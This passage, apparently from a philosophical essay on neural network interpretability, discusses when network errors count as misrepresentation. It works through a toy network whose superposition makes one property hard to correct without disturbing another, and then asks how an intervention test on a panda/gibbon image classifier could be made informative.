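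The errors in the small networks of Stevinson and colleagues come closest to misrepresentation. In the example with three classes and two hidden units, inputs of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 gave readings of 0.49, 0.46 and 0.01, so the network chose the wrong class. The true values are known, the readings are false, and the network's answer depends on those readings. Setting the hidden units to 0.45 and 0.50 would correct the first two readings and the label. But it would move the third reading from 0.01 to −0.04, further from its true value of 0.05, because two units cannot hold three independent numbers. Superposition can therefore cause a misrepresentation and make it hard to correct one property without disturbing another.

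For photographs, whether the test is worth running depends on which property is changed. If an experimenter changes the last hidden layer so that it represents "panda" instead of "gibbon", the output will almost certainly become "panda", since the final step does little more than convert that layer's activity into a label. Saying that this layer misrepresented the panda as a gibbon then adds nothing to saying that the network gave the wrong label, which is Ramsey's complaint. A more informative hypothesis would name a property other than the label, such as fur colour or face shape, and predict that correcting how an earlier layer represents it would restore the right answer.
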